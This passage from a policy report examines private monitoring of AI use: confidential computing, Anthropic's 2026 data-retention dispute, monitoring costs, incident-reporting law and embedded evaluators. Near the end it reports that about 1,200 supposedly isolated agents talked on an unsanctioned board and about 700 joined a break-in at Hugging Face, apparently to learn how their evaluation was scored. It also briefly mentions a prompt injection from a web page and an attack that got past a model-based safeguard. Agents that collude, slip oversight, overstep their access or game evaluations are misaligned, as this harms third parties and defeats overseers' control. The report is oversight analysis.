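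CORDE may be more useful for investigations. In the café example, the user noticed the leak in the log and reported it. The provider then sent an agent into the sealed machine to read the saved conversation. The agent's report identified the web page's instruction as the cause and left out the secret number. A provider could examine a disputed flag the same way, without a human reading the conversation. However, the report could be up to 150 words long, so it could carry more information than 1,000 six-bit signals. It also left out the secret only because a language model followed its instructions, and the CLIOPATRA attack got past that kind of protection. The user could at least read the whole report in the log.

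### Encryption without trusted hardware

Homomorphic encryption avoids the attacks on TEEs because the server has no key for an operator to steal. According to *SpliTEE* (Batan Arachchige, Carpentier and colleagues, 2026), providers don't simply use it because such cryptographic methods require changes to the language model and either heavy computation or a lot of communication. Existing designs also leave part of the work outside the encryption, for instance on the customer's own computer.

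Speed is the main obstacle. In 2023, PUMA, a system that uses secure multi-party computation (MPC) instead of homomorphic encryption, took about five minutes to produce one token from a model with seven billion parameters. At that speed, a 500-token answer would take about 42 hours, compared with about 17 seconds for a chatbot that writes 30 tokens a second. Newer systems are presumably faster, but frontier models are also much larger. A small monitor that assigns one label to a short message is a more realistic use, though under homomorphic encryption only the customer could read the label.

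Batan Arachchige and colleagues therefore combine a TEE with an ordinary GPU. Their design uses random noise to mask the numbers it sends to the GPU, much as Talaria does. With two small models, this was nearly twice as fast as running everything on the sealed processor. Without the noise, an attacker could rebuild prompts from those numbers with about 80% accuracy. But the prompt still sits in an Intel TEE of the type that De Meulemeester and colleagues opened with $159 worth of parts.

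## Whether firms take part, and what the law can require

However well a monitor protects private data, it can't catch attacks at firms that refuse to use it. Its overall result depends on participation as well as accuracy:

share of all attacks caught = share of firms monitored × share of attacks caught at those firms

In Brown and colleagues' simulated traffic, a monitor that compared accounts caught up to 87% of attacks, and one that judged each conversation alone caught 75%. If 70% of firms accepted the first monitor, it would catch about 61% of all attacks. The second would catch more than that if over 81% of firms accepted it. These estimates assume that attackers choose firms at random and that firms that refuse have no monitoring. The assumption of no monitoring fits a firm that downloads a model and runs it on its own servers. It is too pessimistic for a firm that stays with an older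 Claude model, because Anthropic still checks each request there.

Supporters of private monitoring expect more firms to take part if privacy improves, while sceptics expect customers to favour whichever provider monitors least. The dispute that ran from June to September 2026 is the closest thing to a test of these predictions.

### The dispute of 2026 as a test

Reactions to Anthropic's 30-day retention rule were mixed in June. Anthropic published praise for it from the security chiefs of Stripe and the data company Databricks. But Microsoft restricted its staff's use of the new models, and regulated firms such as banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt them, as Willing (2026) reports in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*.

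Anthropic warned in its risk report that it could lose business over the rule if competitors did not adopt it. About a week later, on August 19, OpenAI announced that it would keep offering zero data retention. Without naming Anthropic, OpenAI pointed out that the providers of some recent frontier models required customers to let them keep sensitive content, and that many organisations could not agree to this without breaking their own commitments.

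The next day, according to Popular AI's *Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish* (2026), Reuters reported that Anthropic planned to let business customers hold the retained data themselves. The plan would still have required a 30-day copy. On September 1, Anthropic announced the new design as Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. It also let eligible customers use Fable 5 and 5.1 with zero retention until the system was ready.

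Anthropic probably didn't design its system in response to OpenAI's offer. Kate Jensen, Anthropic's head of Americas, told CNBC that the company had spent hundreds of hours developing it with customers, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*. Anthropic could hardly have done that work in the 13 days after OpenAI's announcement. The temporary exemption looks more like a response to competition, although Anthropic also needed something to offer customers while it finished the system.

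There are no public figures on how many firms refused the new models, delayed using them or moved to a competitor. Even good sales figures would be hard to interpret, because the models were unavailable for 19 of the 84 days between the rule and the concession. The US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw the models, its two most advanced, on June 12, and they did not return until July 1, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

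On September 1, Anthropic also released a better model and made it 75% cheaper to reuse text that Claude had already processed, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*. The same day, it made its safeguards interrupt users less often. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between models, told Axios that his users had wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of those interruptions. A firm that returned to Claude in September might have done so for any of these reasons.

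The remaining evidence comes from statements by customers and an analyst. Stripe, whose security chief had praised the June rule, said in September that the new safeguards would "enable us to use covered frontier models". This suggests that even a public supporter of the rule had not been able to use the models fully under it. Another customer told Anthropic that the safeguards would let it use AI in sensitive parts of its business where it previously couldn't. Apeksha Kaushik, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, expects private monitoring to lower the barrier for banks and healthcare providers, CBINEWS reported. But Anthropic chose which customers to quote, and Kaushik was making a forecast.

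The dispute is therefore good evidence that some large regulated firms stayed away because the provider stored conversations. The provider had strong reasons to listen to them, since it gets most of its revenue from businesses and was preparing to sell shares to the public. There is much less evidence on how many firms will accept the replacement, which opened to customers only in late November (Bonifacic, 2026, *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*).

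The outcome also depended on who objected. Anthropic consulted more than 100 customers, including a quarter of the Fortune 100 and every US bank classed as globally systemically important. Eight members of a group representing the largest banks' security chiefs helped define who would hold the data and the keys, and when a person could look at a conversation. Anthropic does not mention any regulator in its account of these talks. Consumers and other non-enterprise subscribers had no comparable influence, and PYMNTS reports that the June policy still applies to them.

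### Whether competition weakened monitoring

The best evidence for the sceptics is in Anthropic's September announcement. Anthropic repeated that checking interactions one at a time is not enough, but it also gave eligible customers zero retention on Fable, so it could do only roughly that kind of monitoring for them until its new system was ready. On Amazon's cloud, the exemption runs until December 31, 2026, according to HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 on AWS*. Some of Anthropic's largest customers could therefore use its best generally available model for up to four months with monitoring that Anthropic itself considers inadequate.

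The danger was reduced because the exemption covered only internal use by organisations that Anthropic had approved, and the September announcement did not extend it to Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards. But a thief with an engineer's stolen credentials would be using this kind of internal account at a respectable firm. It is unknown whether any attacker benefited, and a monitor without memory would have left little evidence of an attack it missed.

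Anthropic's looser safeguards are harder to interpret. Axios reported that requests about medicine or biology would trigger 85% fewer interventions, and that some users would see about 60% fewer for cybersecurity. If the old filters mostly interrupted harmless work, Anthropic may have made them more accurate without letting more harm through. But it may have simply raised the threshold, which would also let through more dangerous requests. To tell which happened, an outsider would need to know not only the number of interventions but also what share of harmful requests the filters caught before and after the change.

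Whether competition weakened monitoring also depends on the starting point. In May 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI checked only individual requests from customers with zero retention. By December, both had released systems meant to cover related interactions too, for customers who would not let the provider hold readable records. Anthropic had retreated from its June rule, but its customers were moving towards more monitoring than they had in the spring. So were OpenAI's, if its system compares interactions as the company promised.

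Anthropic's rules still tie monitoring to capability. Its *API and data retention* lists the Fable and Mythos models, including the 5.2 versions, as requiring 30-day retention unless Anthropic expressly authorises otherwise. A firm that dislikes the new monitoring can avoid it by using an older, weaker model.

This gives a provider influence over customers only while its best model is clearly better than the alternatives. If a competitor offered an equally good model with less monitoring, a firm could switch without losing anything. Firms can also avoid monitoring by downloading publicly available models and running them themselves. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that spending more computation on each answer can bring smaller models closer to the frontier. As that gap narrows, a provider acting alone will find it harder to insist on monitoring. A rule that applied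 to every provider would prevent them from competing by monitoring less, though it still wouldn't reach models running on customers' own machines.

### Who pays for monitoring

For ordinary text, the cloud charges that customers pay under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards are very small. Suppose that a firm sends Fable 5.1 ten billion tokens in a month, spread over a million requests. At the base price of $10 per million input tokens, it pays $100,000 for the model. The text takes up about 40 gigabytes. If the cloud company charges 2 cents per gigabyte for a month's storage, 9 cents per gigabyte to move it out and half a cent per thousand writes, the extra cost is

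40 × $0.02 + 40 × $0.09 + 1,000 × $0.005 = $9.40

Images and large files would increase the bill, but storage is unlikely to deter a firm that can afford the model.

Staff cost much more. At the error rate used earlier, a firm with 10,000 sessions a month would receive about 57 flags. If each took half an hour to settle, the work would take about 28 hours a month. The firm may also need someone to read alerts at night, since an intrusion can be over in a few hours. Keeping one person on duty for all 168 hours of the week takes at least five employees, allowing for holidays and sickness.

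A large bank already has a security team working around the clock. Pogorelec reports that Anthropic's system packages each suspected threat as a "Safety Case", which the customer can feed into the software its security staff use for other alarms. A firm of 40 people has no night shift, so it would have to hire a security company or leave some alerts until morning. Moving review from the provider to the customer therefore favours large firms, even though small firms get the same software free.

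The least visible drawback of monitoring is legal responsibility for what a flag reveals. If a monitor alerts the bank on Tuesday that someone may be using stolen credentials, and the bank does nothing until Friday, a client whose records were lost will ask why. A bank without a monitor could at least say it didn't know. Providers face the same problem. Much of the criticism of OpenAI after the Tumbler Ridge attack concerned a warning its own system had produced eight months earlier. A provider escapes some of this responsibility when a flag goes only to the customer, so it has a commercial reason to support private monitoring in addition to its customers' wishes.

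Firms that fear this liability may choose not to monitor. The law can counter that by requiring monitoring or by treating a failure to monitor as negligence. It could also protect a firm that investigates a flag promptly but reaches the wrong conclusion.

### What the law requires now

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, comes closest to requiring continuous monitoring. Under Article 72, companies that provide high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, must actively and systematically collect and analyse data on how those systems perform throughout their lifetime. Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents to a national authority. These are incidents that lead to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights.

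The Act as adopted applied these duties to uses such as hiring from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing that date to December 2, 2027 at the latest, as part of its Digital Omnibus. Separate duties for the most capable general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office without undue delay.

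None of this requires a provider to keep users' prompts. The Act does require providers and deployers of high-risk systems to keep any automatically generated logs they control for at least six months, much longer than Anthropic's 30 days. But a log can record when a system ran and what it decided without containing the whole conversation. A deployer can also hold its own logs, so the rule allows zero retention by the provider.

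By contrast, the GDPR's principle of data minimisation limits personal data to what is necessary for a stated purpose, and a related principle limits how long anyone may keep it. The GDPR protects information about people, so it doesn't cover a secret formula. It also sets no fixed period for keeping records, so Anthropic could argue that it needs 30 days of conversations to detect attacks. Willing therefore overstates the law in writing that storing proprietary data with Anthropic violates GDPR requirements.

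That argument was stronger in June than it is now. If automated review of customer-held records catches nearly as many attacks, it is harder to show that the provider needs its own readable copy. Better privacy technology can therefore change what data-protection law allows, even if nobody amends the law. The GDPR also applies to the customer's copy, so a bank that stores a month of conversations has to justify keeping the personal details in them.

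Firms that use Claude through a cloud company have less legal work to do. Anthropic says that on Amazon Bedrock and Google's managed service, the cloud company is the data processor (the GDPR's term for a firm that handles personal data on another's behalf). Pogorelec reports that the cloud company also operates the new safeguards in those services.

In the United States, the main reporting duties for frontier developers come from state laws. California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, and New York's RAISE Act follows on January 1, 2027.

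| Law | Who must report | What triggers a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The system's provider, to a national authority | A serious incident | 15 days after learning of it; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | The model's provider, to the AI Office | A serious incident | Without undue delay |
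| GDPR | The organisation responsible for the data, to a data-protection authority | A breach of personal data, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | Normally 72 hours after learning of it |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, to the state's emergency services office | A critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if lives are in imminent danger |
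| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers, to the state | A safety incident | 72 hours |

Most of these laws would not apply to the bank with the stolen credentials. Summarising client records and writing software are not on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses. California's definition of a critical safety incident mainly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so a theft of client files would not normally qualify. If the thief reached personal data about people in the EU, however, privacy law would probably require the bank to notify a data-protection authority within 72 hours, which would involve a regulator sooner than any of the AI laws would.

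Private monitoring also creates a gap in the AI laws. California requires the model's developer to report serious incidents, but under the new systems the customer investigates and the developer may receive only the incident's category and severity. The developer might never learn that an incident was serious enough to report. The developer could close this gap by requiring customers to tell it about any incident that meets the legal definition. The EU's AI Act already requires deployers of high-risk systems to inform the provider of serious incidents, but that rule doesn't cover a bank's ordinary use of a general-purpose model.

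The US federal government has focused on models before their release. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which the government can examine top models up to 30 days before companies release them. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare describes the result as a licensing system in practice, given the Commerce Department's intervention against Anthropic that month. In November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that the administration would not disclose details. Testing before release can reveal a model's capabilities, but it can't detect later misuse, such as an attack on a bank.

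### Giving regulators more than incident reports

No regulator is known to receive a live feed from a provider's safety monitor. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI mentioned sending signals to a public authority when it announced its new system.

The nearest existing arrangement is the US law that requires companies to report apparent child sexual abuse material. They send reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a non-profit clearinghouse that passes them to the police. This shows that a law can require a company to report what its monitor finds, even for customers with zero retention. But the duty covers one narrowly defined type of illegal material and produces reports about individual cases. A reportable hacking attempt would be much harder to define, because security teams send similar requests for legitimate reasons.

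*Safe beyond sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2024) proposes that governments do more to monitor AI after its release. Regulators would require standard reports from AI companies, fund research into real-world effects and build the capacity to handle sensitive information. The paper cites as a precedent the UK's Office for National Statistics, which continuously receives anonymised payment data from credit-card companies and publishes figures on the economy. This arrangement shows that competitors can regularly give a government body data about private transactions without any customer's purchases being made public.

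The comparison works best for information about who uses which model, the simplest of the three kinds that Stein and Dunlop want companies to share. A provider could report each month how many hospitals, banks or electricity companies use its models without reading any conversations. Regulators would then know which services might fail together if one model had a serious flaw. Business secrecy is a larger obstacle than personal privacy, since competitors would also want this information.

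The second kind covers how people use AI, including misuse and malfunctions, and the precedent for it is weaker. Banks all record the date and amount of a card payment in much the same way, but a flag depends on a monitor's judgement, and one provider's "high severity" may be another's "medium". If a regulator added up the flags, a provider that bought a better monitor would appear to have a worse problem. Regulators would need common definitions and would have to test each monitor on the same examples before comparing the totals.

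Stein and Dunlop's third kind of information is about harm, including near misses and broader effects on society. Collecting it requires investigating incidents as well as counting them. A regulator that learns of ten failures at hospitals needs to know whether they had the same cause, which it couldn't determine from a feed of categories.

They also warn that government scanning of consumers' conversations would limit political freedom, particularly where governments are becoming more authoritarian. They note arguments for monitoring AI use only at businesses that run autonomous agents or work in high-risk industries. That limit would address many of the civil-liberties objections, but it would miss attackers who use consumer accounts.

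Goemans and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, consider how cloud companies could monitor their customers. One option is to check customers' identities, though they note that critics consider this incompatible with some privacy rules. Another is to scan the activity of selected customers automatically and keep logs only when a highly precise classifier detects a particular kind of misuse, such as work on a pathogen. Cloud companies could also look for unusual amounts of computation, which might mean someone was using a model to search a lot of code for security flaws.

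They think these signals would work best together. In the earlier example of a million harmless sessions, the classifier alone produced 5,600 false flags and 90 real ones. Suppose, purely for illustration, that unusual computation accompanies 5% of the false flags and half of the real ones. Acting only when both signals appeared would leave

5,600 × 0.05 = 280 false flags and 90 × 0.5 = 45 real ones

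About 14% of the flags would then be real, up from 1.6%, but the monitor would miss half of the attacks the classifier had caught. It would be better suited to a decision with serious consequences for the customer, such as opening their logs, than to a first warning.

Goemans and colleagues doubt whether content monitoring on this scale would be legally or commercially viable, even with better confidential computing. Their employer, Google, has an interest in the answer because it sells cloud services and would have to do the monitoring. But events later in 2026 support their concern about customers. Banks objected when the provider of a single family of models kept their conversations, and they would probably object more strongly to a cloud company inspecting everything they ran on rented machines.

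A more modest feed would provide noisy daily counts of confirmed incidents by industry and type of harm. The aggregate methods described earlier could protect individual users, but the new monitoring systems make the counts harder to collect. Under the June rule, Anthropic or a cloud company held the flagged conversations in a few places. When customers investigate their own flags, only they know which ones were real. A regulator would have to collect the results from hundreds of firms or require each firm to send the provider a reply of "confirmed" or "false alarm". The reply would reveal little and would help the provider measure its monitor's accuracy.

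### Evaluators inside the companies

Since October, six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, have had employee-like access at Anthropic, according to the company's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

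These arrangements rely on trusted people instead of cryptography. A zero-knowledge proof covers only the statement someone chose to prove, while an evaluator inside the company can ask why they chose it. If a provider left five of its 100 servers unmonitored, an evaluator with an employee's access might find them in an internal inventory or hear about them from an engineer.

People can also investigate questions that nobody wrote down in advance. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, METR examined their behaviour and reasoning in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack, mainly, it seemed, to learn how their evaluation was scored. A count of security flags could have shown that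 something was wrong, but not why so many agents had taken part.

That investigation took place after the attack, and a handful of evaluators could not watch a large provider's live traffic. Their access may not include customers' conversations either. Giving them the same access as a typical employee would not be enough, since most Anthropic staff cannot open retained conversations. When records are stored in the customer's cloud account and encrypted with the customer's keys, neither Anthropic nor METR can open them without the customer's help. Evaluators are therefore better able to check how the monitor works than to review its individual decisions.

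Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom US bank regulators station inside large banks. The daily work may be similar, but bank examiners represent a public authority that can demand records and order a bank to change its practices. METR's access depends on an agreement with Anthropic, and METR cannot make the company act on its findings. A legislature could give independent evaluators a right of access and require them to send serious findings to a regulator. Unlike with a live feed of flags, the regulator would not need to receive any customer's conversations. However, the public would have to trust the evaluators to recognise a problem and report it even when the company objected.
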